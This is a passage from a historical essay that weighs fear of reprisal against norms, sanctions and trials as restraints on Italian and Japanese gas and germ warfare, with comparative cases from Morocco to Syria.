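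The lists of names are also too low, because nobody may have been left to report a family that had died or fled, and many villages kept no medical records. The safest conclusion is that germ attacks killed at least several thousand people. Tens of thousands of deaths is plausible if the attacks caused much of the 1942 cholera, but the higher totals are guesses.

New documents have added more information about the programme's staff than about its victims in the field. WBHM's *New details emerge about Japan's notorious WWII germ warfare program* reports that Japan's national archives released the personnel rosters of Unit 1644 in May 2025. It also reports that a Tokyo court found in 2002 that the army had waged germ warfare, although the Japanese government still says it has no evidence that Unit 731 experimented on Chinese prisoners. In August 2026, a museum at the former Pingfang site published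 files on 156 members of the Hailar branch.

Global Times' *New evidence of the Japanese troops' biological and chemical warfare crimes* describes findings announced in 2026, including genes for cholera toxin in 41 skulls from Nanjing, where Unit 1644 was based. Chinese researchers interpret these as evidence of experiments. The genes indicate that the people had cholera, but people who caught it naturally would also have carried them, so the case for experiments also depends on where and how the bodies were buried.

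### Could the attackers expect to escape blame?

Rider's *Japan's Biological and Chemical Weapons Programs; War Crimes and Atrocities* (2018), a large compilation by an independent researcher, describes germ warfare as "largely deniable" because most attacks could pass for natural outbreaks. Grunden and Tuovinen similarly write that one person can poison food or water without being noticed.

Deniability changes the inequality used earlier for gas. Let p be the chance that someone recognises an outbreak as an attack and identifies the attacker. Outside punishment (s) and retaliation (qL) can follow only if that happens, so the attacker uses germs when

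g > n + p(s + qL)

In the earlier example of an opponent with its own gas, an attacker who struck openly would gain 10 and lose 17, with 3 of the loss from breaking the norm (n) and 14 from expected punishment and retaliation. If the chance of identification (p) is one in four, the loss falls to 3 + 0.25 × 14 = 6.5, and he attacks, as he would whenever p is below one half. The example keeps n the same, although secrecy would also reduce any part of n that comes from public protest.

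Germs may also harm the attacker's own side. If this harm, h, is 4, the total rises from 6.5 to 10.5, and the attacker holds back even though he will probably escape blame. After the cholera of 1942, the Japanese general staff had good reason to think h was large.

By this reasoning, a hidden attack on a strong enemy resembles an open attack on a weak one, because in both cases the attacker expects little or no retaliation. But secrecy also protects the attacker from sanctions and prosecution, so, as with gas, secrecy alone doesn't show whether he feared the victim or outsiders.

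Japan took steps to hide the programme. The units' names referred to clean water and disease prevention, which were also part of their real work. According to the Hailar files, the army recruited some of the branch's men under the names of ordinary infantry units, then sent them to Unit 731 for three months' training. In 1945 Ishii ordered his staff not to contact one another or mention the unit when applying for jobs, according to Global Times' *New NHK documentary shines light on Japanese Unit 731's buried war horrors*.

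Much of this secrecy had another purpose, which was to hide experiments on prisoners. Tsuneishi writes that the people involved understood the experiments were inhumane, and that this was why the army thought secret units necessary. The cover names would have been useful for hiding the experiments even if Japan had never attacked a city.

The attacks on cities were also poorly disguised. Witnesses could see aircraft dropping strange material, and the people of Jinhua collected some of it within weeks of the Ningbo epidemic. If the army had cared above all about avoiding blame, it would probably not have sent bombers over a city centre in the morning. It may have taken less care because China could not retaliate in kind and no other power had yet threatened to do so on China's behalf.

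Partial concealment still helped Japan, because foreign governments were slow to believe Chinese reports. The US National Archives' *Select Documents*, a list of wartime records, includes American intelligence papers on suspected germ attacks in China from 1941 to 1943. Rider writes that Allied analysts dismissed Japan as a germ threat, partly out of racism and partly because they thought the information they had was biased. Those who doubted reports of Japanese gas could examine a spent canister or a burned soldier, but with germs they also had to decide whether an outbreak was natural, and this gave them another reason not to act.

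### The river at Khalkhin Gol

Historians disagree about several details of the 1939 attack. Tsuneishi places it in late August, on the Holsten, a tributary of the Khalkhin Gol, and mentions typhoid and other bacteria that cause stomach and bowel disease. Grunden and Tuovinen name the Khalkhin Gol itself and add cholera. They also list typhus, probably a mistake for typhoid, since typhus is a different disease, spread by lice.

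Both accounts treat the attack as fact. But neither gives evidence that many Soviet soldiers fell ill, and Tsuneishi thinks few did, because the bacteria soon stop being infectious in river water. The only casualty he can identify is a Japanese soldier who spilled contaminated liquid on himself and died of typhoid in a hospital at Hailar. Ishii's group knew that the method was weak, and Tsuneishi believes they went ahead because they wanted to test it in combat.

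The Soviet Union was the kind of enemy that should have deterred Japan. Its defence commissar had threatened in 1938 to answer gas with gas and germs with germs, and Grunden and Tuovinen date the start of the Soviet germ programme to 1925. If Japan held back gas at Khalkhin Gol because it feared a reply, the simplest explanation for the river attack is that Japan did not expect the Soviets to notice it. Typhoid was common enough among soldiers in the field that a few cases would attract no attention.

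Other explanations are possible. Ishii may have acted with only local approval, as the garrison in Taiwan had done with gas in 1930. The high command may also have thought a small germ trial too minor to provoke a wider war, even if the Soviets discovered it, while a gas bombardment would have been a much larger step. No known order explains why germs were acceptable and gas was not, so the case supports the deniability explanation but does not prove that deniability governed the decision.

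Grunden and Tuovinen write that the results encouraged the army to establish more germ units across its empire. But according to Tsuneishi, the units in Beijing, Guangzhou and Nanjing existed by April 1939, before the battle began, and only the one in Singapore came later. The army was evidently committed to the programme before it had tried the weapon.

Japan continued to prepare for germ warfare against the Soviet Union. Global Times describes the Hailar branch as a frontline base for possible attacks across the border. Tanizaki recalled that one section grew bacteria and another tested the toxicity of water sources. The water tests could have been preparation for an attack, but an army fighting in that region also needed to know which water its own men could drink.

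### Proposals to use germs on the Americans

In early 1942 Japanese planners considered dropping plague fleas on the American and Filipino troops holding out on the Bataan peninsula in the Philippines. According to Cox, the defenders surrendered before the plan could go ahead. The Japanese army had forbidden its field commanders to use gas on these troops. If the army seriously intended to use plague, it was more willing to risk American retaliation for germs than for gas. The United States did not set up a formal germ weapons programme until 1943, so in 1942 it could have replied with gas but not with germs.

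In *A World War II Japanese Bioweapon in San Francisco?*, Roblin (2017) points out that plague on Bataan would probably have infected the Japanese troops who were about to capture it. Nobody seems to have given this as a reason for stopping. The army's cholera losses in Zhejiang came a few months later and would have made such a plan harder to defend.

Cox also mentions reports that Japan tried to use germs on American marines at Iwo Jima in 1945. Gliders were to carry the germs but never reached Unit 731. If the reports are true, a lack of transport stopped the attack, rather than fear of reprisal. In 2025 the Australian radio station 2LT reported on research by Lim Shao Bin, who believes that the Japanese released plague fleas in Burma. An American alert of early 1944 described aircraft dropping suspicious containers along the Burma-China border. Neither the alert nor Lim's theory proves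 an attack on Allied troops.

The most ambitious plans were for attacks on the United States. From November 1944 to April 1945, Japan released about 9,300 balloons carrying fire and explosive bombs across the Pacific. China Daily (2015), reporting from a museum at the army's former Noborito laboratory, says the initial plans included rinderpest, the cattle plague virus. Takada Teiji, an engineer on the project, later denied that anyone had considered a germ payload. But *FBI Documents Allege Japan Used Germ Warfare in Attack on US* (2024) cites Amanda Kay McVety's history of rinderpest, in which a man who had worked with the laboratory testified that its scientists intended to use the virus. The museum's exhibits, which EurAsian Times' *80 Years Of Operation Fu-Go* describes, support that testimony, and Takada may not have known of the plan.

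Postwar accounts say that army leaders abandoned cattle plague (rinderpest) because they feared the Americans would retaliate by burning Japan's rice crop. If these accounts are accurate, they are the best evidence that fear of reprisal restrained Japan's use of germs. The Americans could have burned the rice with fire bombs, without replying in kind. Japan also had little chance of passing off the disease as natural. The National Archives list records American fears in 1945 that the balloons carried germs, and an outbreak of rinderpest in American cattle would have immediately raised suspicion of Japan.

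Ishii's last major plan, Cherry Blossoms at Night, was to attack cities in southern California with plague-infected fleas from aircraft launched by submarines. The planners completed it in March 1945 and saw it as revenge for the burning of Japanese cities. Japan could not have hidden its responsibility, because the pilots were to crash their aircraft into the targets.

General Umezu Yoshijirō, the army chief of staff, rejected the plan. Cox says he did so partly because it needed five large submarines that the navy did not have. SOFREP's *The Terrifying Cherry Blossoms at Night of the Japanese Military* also quotes Umezu as warning of "an endless battle of humanity against bacteria" that would earn Japan the world's derision. This would be important evidence of a norm at the top of the army, and of a fear that the disease would get out of control. But the site gives no source for the quotation,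 which fits awkwardly with Cox's account that Umezu became interested again in August, when more submarines seemed likely.

Preparations may have continued despite the veto. Toshimi Mizobuchi, who trained recruits for Unit 731, later said that planners meant to use 20 of the men who arrived in Harbin in July 1945. He gave the target date as 22 September, but Japan surrendered before then. His account appears on the history site Weapons and Warfare.

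Fear of American retaliation is not one of the two reasons reported for Umezu's veto. By the spring of 1945 that threat was a weaker deterrent, because American bombers were already burning Japanese cities. Gas could still have made matters worse, and the same high command was taking care not to give the Americans a reason to use it. If Umezu did reconsider in August, when Japan was close to defeat, he was willing to risk American retaliation for an attack that nobody could have mistaken for a natural outbreak.

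## Did sanctions, publicity or trials protect the victims?

Ethiopia and China could not reply in kind, but other governments could have punished the attacker for using gas and germs by cutting off trade, publishing what they knew, or putting those responsible on trial. In the earlier inequality, s is the outside punishment of this kind that an attacker expects.

The League of Nations condemned Italy in October 1935 for invading Ethiopia, and its sanctions began on 18 November, about five weeks before the first gas attack. Italy was already being punished for the invasion, so the League gave Mussolini a reason to avoid gas only if using it would bring further measures.

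### Ethiopia's protests

On 30 December 1935 Haile Selassie telegraphed Joseph Avenol, the League's secretary-general, accusing Italy of using gas at the Takkaze to exterminate the civilian population. Two days later he reported gas attacks in the Ogaden, in the south-east. He also asked French and American diplomats in Addis Ababa to help uphold the Geneva Protocol, but neither government acted. On 3 January Ethiopia requested an impartial inquiry. Carnevale traces these appeals in the League's files.

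On 30 December Italian aircraft bombed a Swedish Red Cross field hospital at Melka Dida in the south. The raid became world news and drew attention away from the Takkaze. It had also involved gas. *The cross in the crosshairs*, an International Committee of the Red Cross article on photographs in its archive, counts 252 kilograms of mustard gas among the bombs and puts the dead at 42. Yet in May 1936 the Swedish foreign minister told the League that his government had information pointing to gas but had not thought it necessary to investigate. His letter appears in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Charges Against War Criminals*, Ethiopia's later file against Badoglio.

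Italy answered with accusations of its own, sending the League photographs of mutilated Italian soldiers. Its delegate, Aloisi, refused a request to keep them out of the League's Official Journal. Some of these atrocities were real, which made it easier for reluctant governments to treat both sides as offenders.

When the League's Council met on 20 January, the Ethiopian delegate, Wolde Mariam, again asked for an inquiry. The Council ignored his statement and decided that any investigation was a matter for the Red Cross. In March, after gas attacks at Quoram, Ethiopia appealed to every government that had signed the Protocol. Only the United States replied, saying it could do nothing because it had not ratified the Protocol. Even governments that had ratified it had no duty under its terms to defend a victim.

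### Eden and Flandin

The League took up the use of gas only in late March. Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish diplomat who chaired the Committee of Thirteen (the Council without Italy), asked the Italian government for information about gas and the bombing of hospitals. On 29 March Italian aircraft bombed Harar, which Ethiopia had declared an open city that it would not defend. The raid angered the British public, and members of Parliament demanded that the League hold Italy to account.

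Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, also argued at a meeting of ministers on 30 March that Britain had to act to prevent the dictatorships from using gas in a future European war. He was evidently not confident that its use would remain confined to colonial campaigns. The British colony of Malta had built gas shelters before Italy invaded Ethiopia.

The Committee of Thirteen first discussed Ethiopia's complaints on 8 April. Eden wanted an inquiry into Italian conduct alone. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French foreign minister, insisted that it cover both sides, and the committee agreed. Eden objected that gas was "the act of a government", while undisciplined Ethiopian troops had carried out the mutilations. The distinction was sound, since Mussolini had personally authorised gas and nobody produced a comparable Ethiopian order.

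The next day the British delegation surprised the committee with a confidential file of evidence, which Carnevale calls incontrovertible. It quoted Captain Marius Brophil, a former British officer who organised transport for the Ethiopian Red Cross. In *Death from the Ethiopian Sky*, Brophil (1936) told British readers that his ambulance had received its first mustard gas victims in the last week of December. France still refused to accuse Italy. That afternoon the committee asked both governments to stop violating the laws of war, and Ethiopia protested at being treated the same as its invader.

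On 20 April Eden said openly in the Council that Italy had used gas, but only the Portuguese and Australian delegates supported him. The League took decisions by consensus, as Grip and Hart point out, so French opposition was enough to block action. The Ethiopian army in the north had already lost its last major battle. An inquiry could no longer have saved it, though it might have made Italy more cautious about gassing rebels later.

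Haile Selassie addressed the League's Assembly in Geneva on 30 June. Italian journalists whistled at him until guards carried them out. He accused the League's members of breaking Article 16 of its Covenant, under which a member that went to war unlawfully was treated as having attacked all the others. He also complained that Italy had been free to move troops and supplies through the Suez Canal. Mussolini had authorised gas against the Ethiopian resistance on 8 June, and Britain had decided two weeks before the speech to end sanctions.

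### Why the League left out oil

The sanctions stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, most purchases of Italian goods, and exports to Italy of some materials, including rubber and tin. They did not cover oil, coal or steel. Oil was the most serious omission, because Italy produced almost none and its aircraft, trucks and ships needed it.

One reason the League did not impose an oil embargo on Italy was that the United States, a large oil producer, was not a member. President Roosevelt's government asked American companies not to increase their sales to Italy but had no legal power to stop them. Member governments could therefore argue that an embargo would only transfer the trade to American firms.

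Britain and France also feared war. Mussolini let them know that he would treat an oil embargo as a hostile act. The British navy expected to defeat Italy but did not want to lose ships that it might need against Germany or Japan, and it doubted that France would help. Closing the Suez Canal would also have risked war, and an 1888 treaty required the canal to stay open even in wartime.

In December 1935 Eden's predecessor, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a peace plan that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, and Hoare had to resign, but the negotiations had already delayed a decision on oil. In early March 1936 Eden said that Britain would support an oil embargo, but Flandin asked for another attempt at peace first. On 7 March German troops entered the Rhineland, the German border region that the peace treaties had demilitarised,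 and France became even less willing to quarrel with Italy.

Britain and France saw Italy as a possible partner against Germany. In 1934, when Austrian Nazis murdered the chancellor, Mussolini had sent troops to the Austrian border to discourage a German takeover. In April 1935 he joined them at Stresa in opposing German treaty violations. Baudendistel, a historian of the Red Cross in the Ethiopian war, writes that many League members had never intended to apply the Covenant strictly for Ethiopia's benefit. They had designed collective security to keep the peace in Europe, and the dispute over Ethiopia now threatened that peace.

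The policy failed to keep Mussolini from allying himself with Hitler. It is less clear whether an oil embargo would have saved Ethiopia. Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that it would have forced him to withdraw within a week, but Mussolini may have been exaggerating to flatter his host or mock the League. In February 1936 the League's experts estimated that a universal embargo would take about three to three and a half months to work. An embargo imposed in November 1935 could therefore have hurt Italy by March, but one imposed in February would probably have come too late, because Addis Ababa fell on 5 May.

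An oil embargo could in principle have deterred gas attacks as effectively as retaliation in kind. If an embargo would have harmed the attacker in the earlier example as much as retaliation, a one-in-six chance of an embargo would also have been enough to stop him.

The threat of an oil embargo lacked credibility because the governments that could have cut off Italy's oil would have risked war to protect another country's soldiers. Soldiers under gas attack, by contrast, have an obvious reason to use gas themselves. Mussolini briefly paused gas attacks in January 1936, while the embargo was still under discussion, possibly to avoid provoking it. By February, when his air force dropped hundreds of gas bombs, the League had debated an oil embargo for three months without imposing one.

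### Why the Red Cross stayed silent

The Council had left any investigation to the Red Cross, whose international committee had two delegates in Ethiopia, the lawyer Sydney Brown and the doctor Marcel Junod. In March 1936 Junod saw an Italian aircraft release a fine, oily rain that burned any skin it touched. He reported that the gas had severely injured thousands of soldiers. *What did the Italians ever do for Ethiopia or Eritrea* (Plaut, 2014) reproduces a newspaper article that quotes the report.

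On 8 April Avenol asked the committee for its information on gas. The committee refused the next day, citing its neutrality. Its president, Max Huber, later wrote that such a body must always be able to offer every side an objective judgement, free from any suspicion of bias. There was also a practical argument for refusing, since a committee that gave evidence against one government might lose access to that government's prisoners in this war or a later one. But Italy had declined the committee's medical help and ignored its requests to visit prisoners, so it had little access to lose in Ethiopia.

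Huber gave a different reason within the committee. *Force versus law* quotes the minutes of a meeting on 3 July 1936, at which a member named Odier asked how to reconcile the duty of silence with the duty to speak for the human conscience. Huber, the president, replied, "We kept silent because we did not know the truth." This is hard to accept, because the committee had Junod's reports, and Odier had been present on 23 March when Maximilian Belau, a Polish doctor, gave evidence in Geneva. Belau described Italian gas attacks and said that his captors had tortured him into signing a denial that Italy had bombed the hospital at Dessie.

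Personal ties may have made the committee more willing to doubt such evidence. Huber was a friend of Aloisi, Italy's delegate to the League. Étienne Clouzot, the head of the committee's secretariat, accepted an Italian decoration a month after the invasion. He doubted the gas attacks even though he had access to the delegates' reports. In late March a delegation went to Rome to discuss the bombing of hospitals. By the ICRC's own account, it spent part of its time sightseeing and attending society dinners, and left without questioning the contradictions in Italy's explanations.

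Baudendistel thinks most members of the committee, and probably both delegates, shared the common European belief that Africans needed a European master. Because people rarely said so openly, he cannot measure the belief's effect on particular decisions, but he has little doubt that it had some.

The committee did raise the use of gas in private. According to one member's memoirs, Huber mentioned it to Mussolini in Rome, though another member's account of the meeting leaves this out. Huber also wrote to the president of the Italian Red Cross in April. The reply came on 11 May, after Italy had won, and repeated the false claim that Ethiopian conduct had made gas necessary.

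The committee had not always kept silent about the choice of weapons, though it could have argued that the Geneva Conventions covered only the wounded and prisoners. In February 1918 it publicly appealed to all the warring powers to stop using gas, and in 1967 it twice condemned gas attacks in Yemen. Its staff had not seen the Yemen attacks, whereas Junod had seen one in Ethiopia.

Junod's evidence might have embarrassed Flandin, but it would probably not have changed French policy, because France's objections were political and Britain had already given the committee strong proof. The Red Cross's silence did more harm to the historical record. Its December 1936 report on the hospital bombings gave Italy the benefit of the doubt in every case, after Junod had let Italy comment on his conclusions. Brown, who had accused his colleagues of passivity, lost his job.

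### China's appeals

China was even less likely to get help from the League. Japan had announced in 1933 that it was leaving, after the League condemned its occupation of Manchuria, and no government wanted to repeat the failure over Ethiopia. In May 1938 China complained to the League's Council about Japan's use of gas. The Council passed a resolution recalling that international law condemned toxic gas and asking governments to send in any information they obtained. The League imposed no collective sanctions on Japan.

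The United States stopped its oil exports to Japan in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, where they threatened British, Dutch and American interests. Japan had by then been using gas in China for four years, but that was not the reason for the embargo. As with Roosevelt's warning about gas in 1942, American help came only after the United States had its own reasons to oppose Japan.

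Japan's 1937 ban on lethal gas and Italy's press censorship suggest that both countries took foreign opinion seriously. Fear of outside punishment affected when they used gas and how hard they tried to hide it, but it did not stop either of them. That fear weakened as they learned that protests led to no new penalties. Publicity could protect the victims only if it persuaded a government to risk or give up something for them.

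### Why no international court tried the Italians

After Haile Selassie returned to the throne in 1941, he tried to bring Italian commanders to trial. The United Nations War Crimes Commission, which the Allies set up in London in 1943, collected evidence against suspects but had no court of its own. Ethiopia's file accused Badoglio of bombing hospitals, bombing undefended places, using gas and destroying churches. It listed gas attacks by place and date from 22 December 1935 and described the list as far from complete.

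Carnevale blames British obstruction for the commission's failure to discuss the charges seriously. British officials argued that the commission should deal only with the world war, which would have excluded everything Italy did in 1935 and 1936. They also had political reasons for protecting Badoglio. He had become prime minister after Mussolini's fall in 1943, signed Italy's surrender and brought the country into the war against Germany. Putting him on trial would have weakened the conservative politicians Britain wanted to govern Italy rather than the communists.

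The 1947 peace treaty required Italy to hand over people accused of war crimes, and the commission eventually accepted that Badoglio, Graziani and several others had a case to answer. Italy surrendered none of them to Ethiopia, and the Allies did not insist. In 1950 an Italian military court sentenced Graziani to 19 years in prison, but for collaborating with Germany. He was free within months.

### The Tokyo trial and the immunity deal

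The Allies tried 28 Japanese leaders at Tokyo between 1946 and 1948. The indictment accused Japan of using poison gas in China, and Thomas Morrow, an American prosecutor, went there to collect evidence. MacArthur's chemical officers were completing their own long report on Japanese gas in the same months. But the prosecution never pursued the charge, and the judgment did not address it.

Historians generally think the gas charges against Japanese leaders were dropped because the American army wanted to remain free to use gas. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and a conviction would have strengthened the argument that customary law bound it anyway. American planners had considered using gas on Japanese troops only a year before. Japan had not ratified the Protocol either, which made prosecution legally difficult, but the indictment got around this by relying on the older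 Hague rules against poison.

Germ warfare received even less attention. In August 1946 another American prosecutor, David Sutton, told the court that a Japanese unit in Nanjing had experimented on prisoners with poisonous serums. The judges asked for more evidence, but he had none ready, and the subject was dropped.

By then American scientists were already questioning Ishii and his colleagues. In early 1947 the Soviet Union asked to interrogate them too. Ishii offered to tell the Americans everything in return for a written promise of immunity for himself, his superiors and his subordinates. Officials in Washington debated the offer for months. The State Department feared that a written promise would later embarrass the United States. Military and intelligence officials considered the data more valuable than prosecutions and worried that a public trial would reveal the data to the Soviet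 Union. The Americans obtained the data and prosecuted none of the men who supplied it.

The data was valuable because no American laboratory could lawfully have produced it. It included the doses of bacteria needed to infect human beings. Ishii therefore protected himself by handing over the results of the crimes for which he might have stood trial. In the inequality, s is therefore close to zero for anyone who expects a powerful government to want what he has learned. Ishii could hardly have counted on such a bargain when he began, so it does not explain his earlier conduct.

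### Khabarovsk, 1949

The Soviet Union held its own trial in Khabarovsk in the last week of December 1949. The 12 defendants included General Yamada and several officers of Unit 731, all captured in 1945. The court convicted all of them of preparing and using germ weapons and sentenced them to between 2 and 25 years in labour camps. The surviving prisoners had returned to Japan by the end of 1956.

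American officials dismissed the Khabarovsk trial as propaganda. It served Soviet purposes by drawing attention to the scientists whom the United States was protecting, and the defendants had by then spent four years in Soviet custody. But Japanese and American records have since confirmed much of their testimony about human experiments and attacks on Chinese cities. Confessions that such records don't support need more caution, especially on numbers or on plans to attack the Soviet Union.

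These trials could have protected the people whom Italy and Japan attacked only if commanders had feared prosecution beforehand. No court had punished anyone for using gas in the First World War, so an officer in 1935 or 1940 had little reason to expect punishment. Fear of prosecution came at the end of the war, when the attacks were over. The Japanese army then burned its records and Ishii told his staff to keep quiet, which limited what investigators could learn.

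### The Tokyo ruling of 2002

In 1997 Chinese survivors of Japanese germ attacks and relatives of those killed sued the Japanese government in Tokyo. The 180 plaintiffs asked for an apology and ten million yen each. On 27 August 2002 the Tokyo District Court found that Unit 731 and its sister units had spread plague and cholera in China on the army's orders, causing many deaths. It also held that the attacks violated customary international law as expressed in the Geneva Protocol. On that view, the ban on germ weapons bound Japan even though it had not ratified the treaty.

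The court nevertheless refused compensation. It reasoned that international law gave individuals no right to sue a foreign state for war damage, and that China had given up its claims against Japan when the two countries restored relations in 1972. The plaintiffs appealed, and Japan's Supreme Court rejected their case in 2007.

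## Do the cases show that restraint rested on reprisal rather than norms?

The gas attacks on Ethiopia and China do not establish that fear of reprisal, rather than a norm, kept gas off the battlefields of Europe. Both victims were unable to reply in kind, but they also differed from the major powers in other ways that would have made gas attacks more likely. Other one-sided wars help to separate the effects of some of these differences, and statistical studies of the laws of war help to a lesser degree.

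### What an attack on a defenceless enemy can prove

When neither the victim nor an ally can retaliate in kind, the attacker has no such reprisal to fear (qL drops out). An attack then shows only that the gain (g) was greater than the attacker's reluctance to break the norm (n) and the expected outside punishment (s) combined. It does not show that the attacker had no reluctance. If the gain was 10 and the expected punishment 2, the attack would go ahead whether the reluctance was 0 or 7.

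Nor does the attack show that the major powers needed the threat of reprisal to restrain them. That threat matters only if the gain from gas exceeds n + s, because otherwise the attacker would hold back without it. In the earlier example, the gain did not exceed n + s against an enemy with good masks and suits. The table gives the lowest chance of retaliation that would deter the attacker at different levels of protection, with L at 30 as before.

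| Enemy's protection | g | n + s | Lowest q that stops the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| Some masks, little training | 7 | 5 | 1 in 15 |
| Good masks, suits and training | 4 | 5 | No threat needed |

Much therefore depends on how far protection reduced the gain from using gas, which nobody can measure precisely. Armies kept firing gas at masked troops until the end of the First World War, so there was still some gain. But by 1918 both sides were already using gas, so firing more broke no limit and provoked no new kind of reply. We therefore cannot infer from their conduct whether the gain would have been large enough to make starting a gas war worthwhile in 1940.

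The reprisal view is stronger for cities, because civilians had less protection and training than soldiers. But even against cities, Churchill's advisers thought in 1944 that explosives were a better use of his bombers than gas. General Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote that the Allies controlled the air so completely by the time of the Normandy landings that a German gas attack could have had incalculable consequences for Germany. He was writing for the US Army after Germany's defeat, so his account has the same weakness as Göring's.

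Looking only at gas attacks also leaves out the wars in which nobody used gas. Since 1918 nearly all the victims of gas have been unable to reply in kind, but most opponents without gas have not been attacked with it, so inability to retaliate does not by itself predict an attack well. The ability to retaliate does not guarantee safety either, since Germany attacked France and Britain with chlorine in 1915 although both had the industry to reply in kind.

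The answer also depends on which attacks count. *Collections* (2020), an essay on a history blog, considers only the battlefield use of lethal agents against soldiers or civilians, and leaves out genocide, irritants and defoliants. By that definition, Germany showed restraint in its war in Europe, although it murdered Jews with gas in the same years. A general revulsion at killing people with gas cannot have held back a government that built gas chambers. Its restraint on the battlefield must have had a narrower basis, such as fear of reprisal, the limited usefulness of gas or a rule that applied only to war.

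### Race, doctrine and regime

Ethiopians and Chinese also lacked the standing that European governments granted one another. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Westerners' contempt for Ethiopians made their lives seem dispensable, and that European governments had earlier known about Spain's use of mustard gas in Morocco but kept quiet. The article also quotes Churchill's support for using gas against "uncivilised tribes". His 1919 note defended tear gas in particular, so the quotation is weaker evidence of a wish to kill with gas than it sounds, but he was clearly willing to treat some peoples differently from others.

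The attackers also differed from the powers that held back, but the type of government is not enough to explain who used gas. Italy and Japan had prepared for gas warfare, and neither government had to answer to a free press or an independent parliament, whereas voters might have restrained a democracy. But British aircraft dropped bombs of arsenic smoke on Bolshevik troops in northern Russia in 1919, and Nazi Germany, a dictatorship with plenty of gas by the middle of the war, did not start a gas war.

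To separate these explanations, we need cases in which the victim's ability to reply in kind, its protection and its standing with the attacker would not all lead us to expect the same outcome. The table shows the first two factors for several wars outside Ethiopia and China, and for Japan's border war with the Soviet Union.

| Attacker and opponent | Could the opponent reply in kind? | Opponent's protection | Did the attacker use gas? |
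|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and the Rif fighters, 1921–27 | No | Almost none | Yes |
| Italy and Libyan rebels, 1920s and 1930 | No | Almost none | Yes |
| Egypt and Yemeni royalists, 1963–67 | No | Almost none | Yes |
| Iraq and Iran, 1983–88 | Not at first | Poor, then better | Yes |
| Iraq and the Kurds, 1987–88 | No | Almost none | Yes |
| Syria and its rebels, from 2013 | Hardly | Poor | Yes |
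| Germany and Poland, 1939 | Barely, but its allies could | Some | No |
| Soviet Union and Finland, 1939–40 | No | Some | No |
| Japan and the Soviet Union, 1939 | Yes | Poorly trained, in Japan's view | No |

Every attack in the table began against an opponent with neither gas nor good protection. The cases of restraint vary more, so they are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

### Gas in other one-sided wars

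In July 1921 fighters from the Rif, a mountain region of northern Morocco, destroyed a Spanish army at Annual. The next month General Dámaso Berenguer, the Spanish high commissioner, told his government that he had always opposed using asphyxiating gas on the local people, but after what they had done he would use it with real pleasure. Spain had little gas, so it hired Hugo Stoltzenberg, the German chemist who also helped Italy, to build a factory near Madrid. By 1924 Spanish aircraft were dropping mustard gas on villages and markets.

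Berenguer was writing to his own minister, so his message is good evidence that he recognised a norm and that defeat and anger overcame it. The case also counts against the view that an army needs an established habit of gas warfare before it will use gas, because Spain decided it wanted to use gas before it built its arsenal. The case does not help us choose between reprisal and military usefulness as explanations, because the Rif fighters had neither gas to retaliate with nor masks to protect themselves.

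Italy's attacks in Libya add little independent evidence, because the same air force later bombed Ethiopia. In July 1930 it dropped mustard gas on Tazerbo, an oasis where rebels had taken refuge. The Geneva Protocol, which Italy had joined two years earlier, did not cover rebels.

Egypt used gas in Yemen while fighting for a republican government against royalists in the mountains. The worst reported attack, on the village of Kitaf in January 1967, killed about 200 people. Egypt denied using gas. Europe's ranking of "civilised" peoples above colonial ones cannot easily explain this case, since Egypt had itself been under British control and was attacking fellow Arabs. In June 1967 Egypt fought Israel, which was far better able to punish a gas attack than the royalists were, and Egypt did not use gas even as it lost. This is consistent with fear of reprisal, but the war lasted only six days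 and Egypt lost most of its air force on the first morning.

Iraq used gas when a war was going badly, as Italy and Japan had done. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft book on wartime compliance, dates Iraq's first violation to October 1983, three years into the war with Iran. Iranian forces were gaining ground at the time, but the fighting was still along the border and Iraq was not close to defeat. Gas was also unusually useful because the front was nearly static and Iran attacked with massed infantry. Iran then acquired more masks and antidotes, and may have used a little gas itself in 1987, though this is disputed. Iraq still used gas heavily in its 1988 offensives. Iran's small and doubtful ability to reply in kind did not stop Iraq, as the inequality would predict when q and L are both low.

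Iraq's conduct in 1991 is a better test, because the same government faced a strong enemy and a weak one within weeks. It did not use gas against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. In March, soon after the ceasefire, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin bombs on Shia rebels near Karbala, as Iraqi officials later told weapons inspectors. The army and its stocks were the same in both cases, so the difference cannot be due to military habit. Fear of reprisal would explain it, since the United States had threatened severe consequences. But so would the military usefulness of gas, because coalition troops had masks and suits and advanced quickly, while the rebels had little protection.

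Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities during the same war, all with explosive warheads. Israel had issued masks to civilians, but masks explain Iraq's restraint less fully here than on the battlefield, because even an ineffective gas attack would have caused terror. Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so this is some of the better evidence outside the Second World War that fear of reprisal led to restraint, although Iraq's engineers may also have doubted that their gas warheads would work.

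Syria had built up its nerve gas largely as a counterweight to Israel, but used it on its own people. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed at least several hundred people. Colonial status cannot explain why a government gassed its own citizens, although sectarian hatred may have played a part. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes the response to Syria's use of gas as global condemnation with inconsistent enforcement. After the 2013 attack, Syria agreed under American and Russian pressure to give up its declared stocks. When it used sarin again in 2017, the United States fired missiles at the air base involved. Outside punishment was therefore possible, but too uncertain to protect the victims.

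### Weak opponents who escaped gas

Germany's invasion of Poland in September 1939 seems at first to contradict the reprisal view. Germany had gas, Poland had almost none, and the Nazi leadership despised the Poles. On 8 September, German soldiers trying to clear a bridge near Jasło set off Polish mines filled with mustard gas, and two or three of the soldiers died. Germany protested but did not answer with gas, even though the mines gave it an excuse.

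Germany's restraint in Poland fits nearly every explanation. Poland's allies, Britain and France, had gas and had just exchanged promises with Germany to observe the Geneva Protocol. Germany was winning quickly without gas, and its stocks were still modest. The case does count against the idea that racial contempt is enough to cause a gas attack. So does German conduct on the eastern front, where Germany starved and shot millions of Soviet prisoners and civilians but did not begin a general gas war.

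The Soviet Union had stronger reasons to use gas on Finland. It invaded in November 1939 and lost over 100,000 men in about three and a half months against a much smaller army. Finland had no gas to reply with, and no ally had promised to reply for it. The simplest form of the reprisal view would predict a gas attack.

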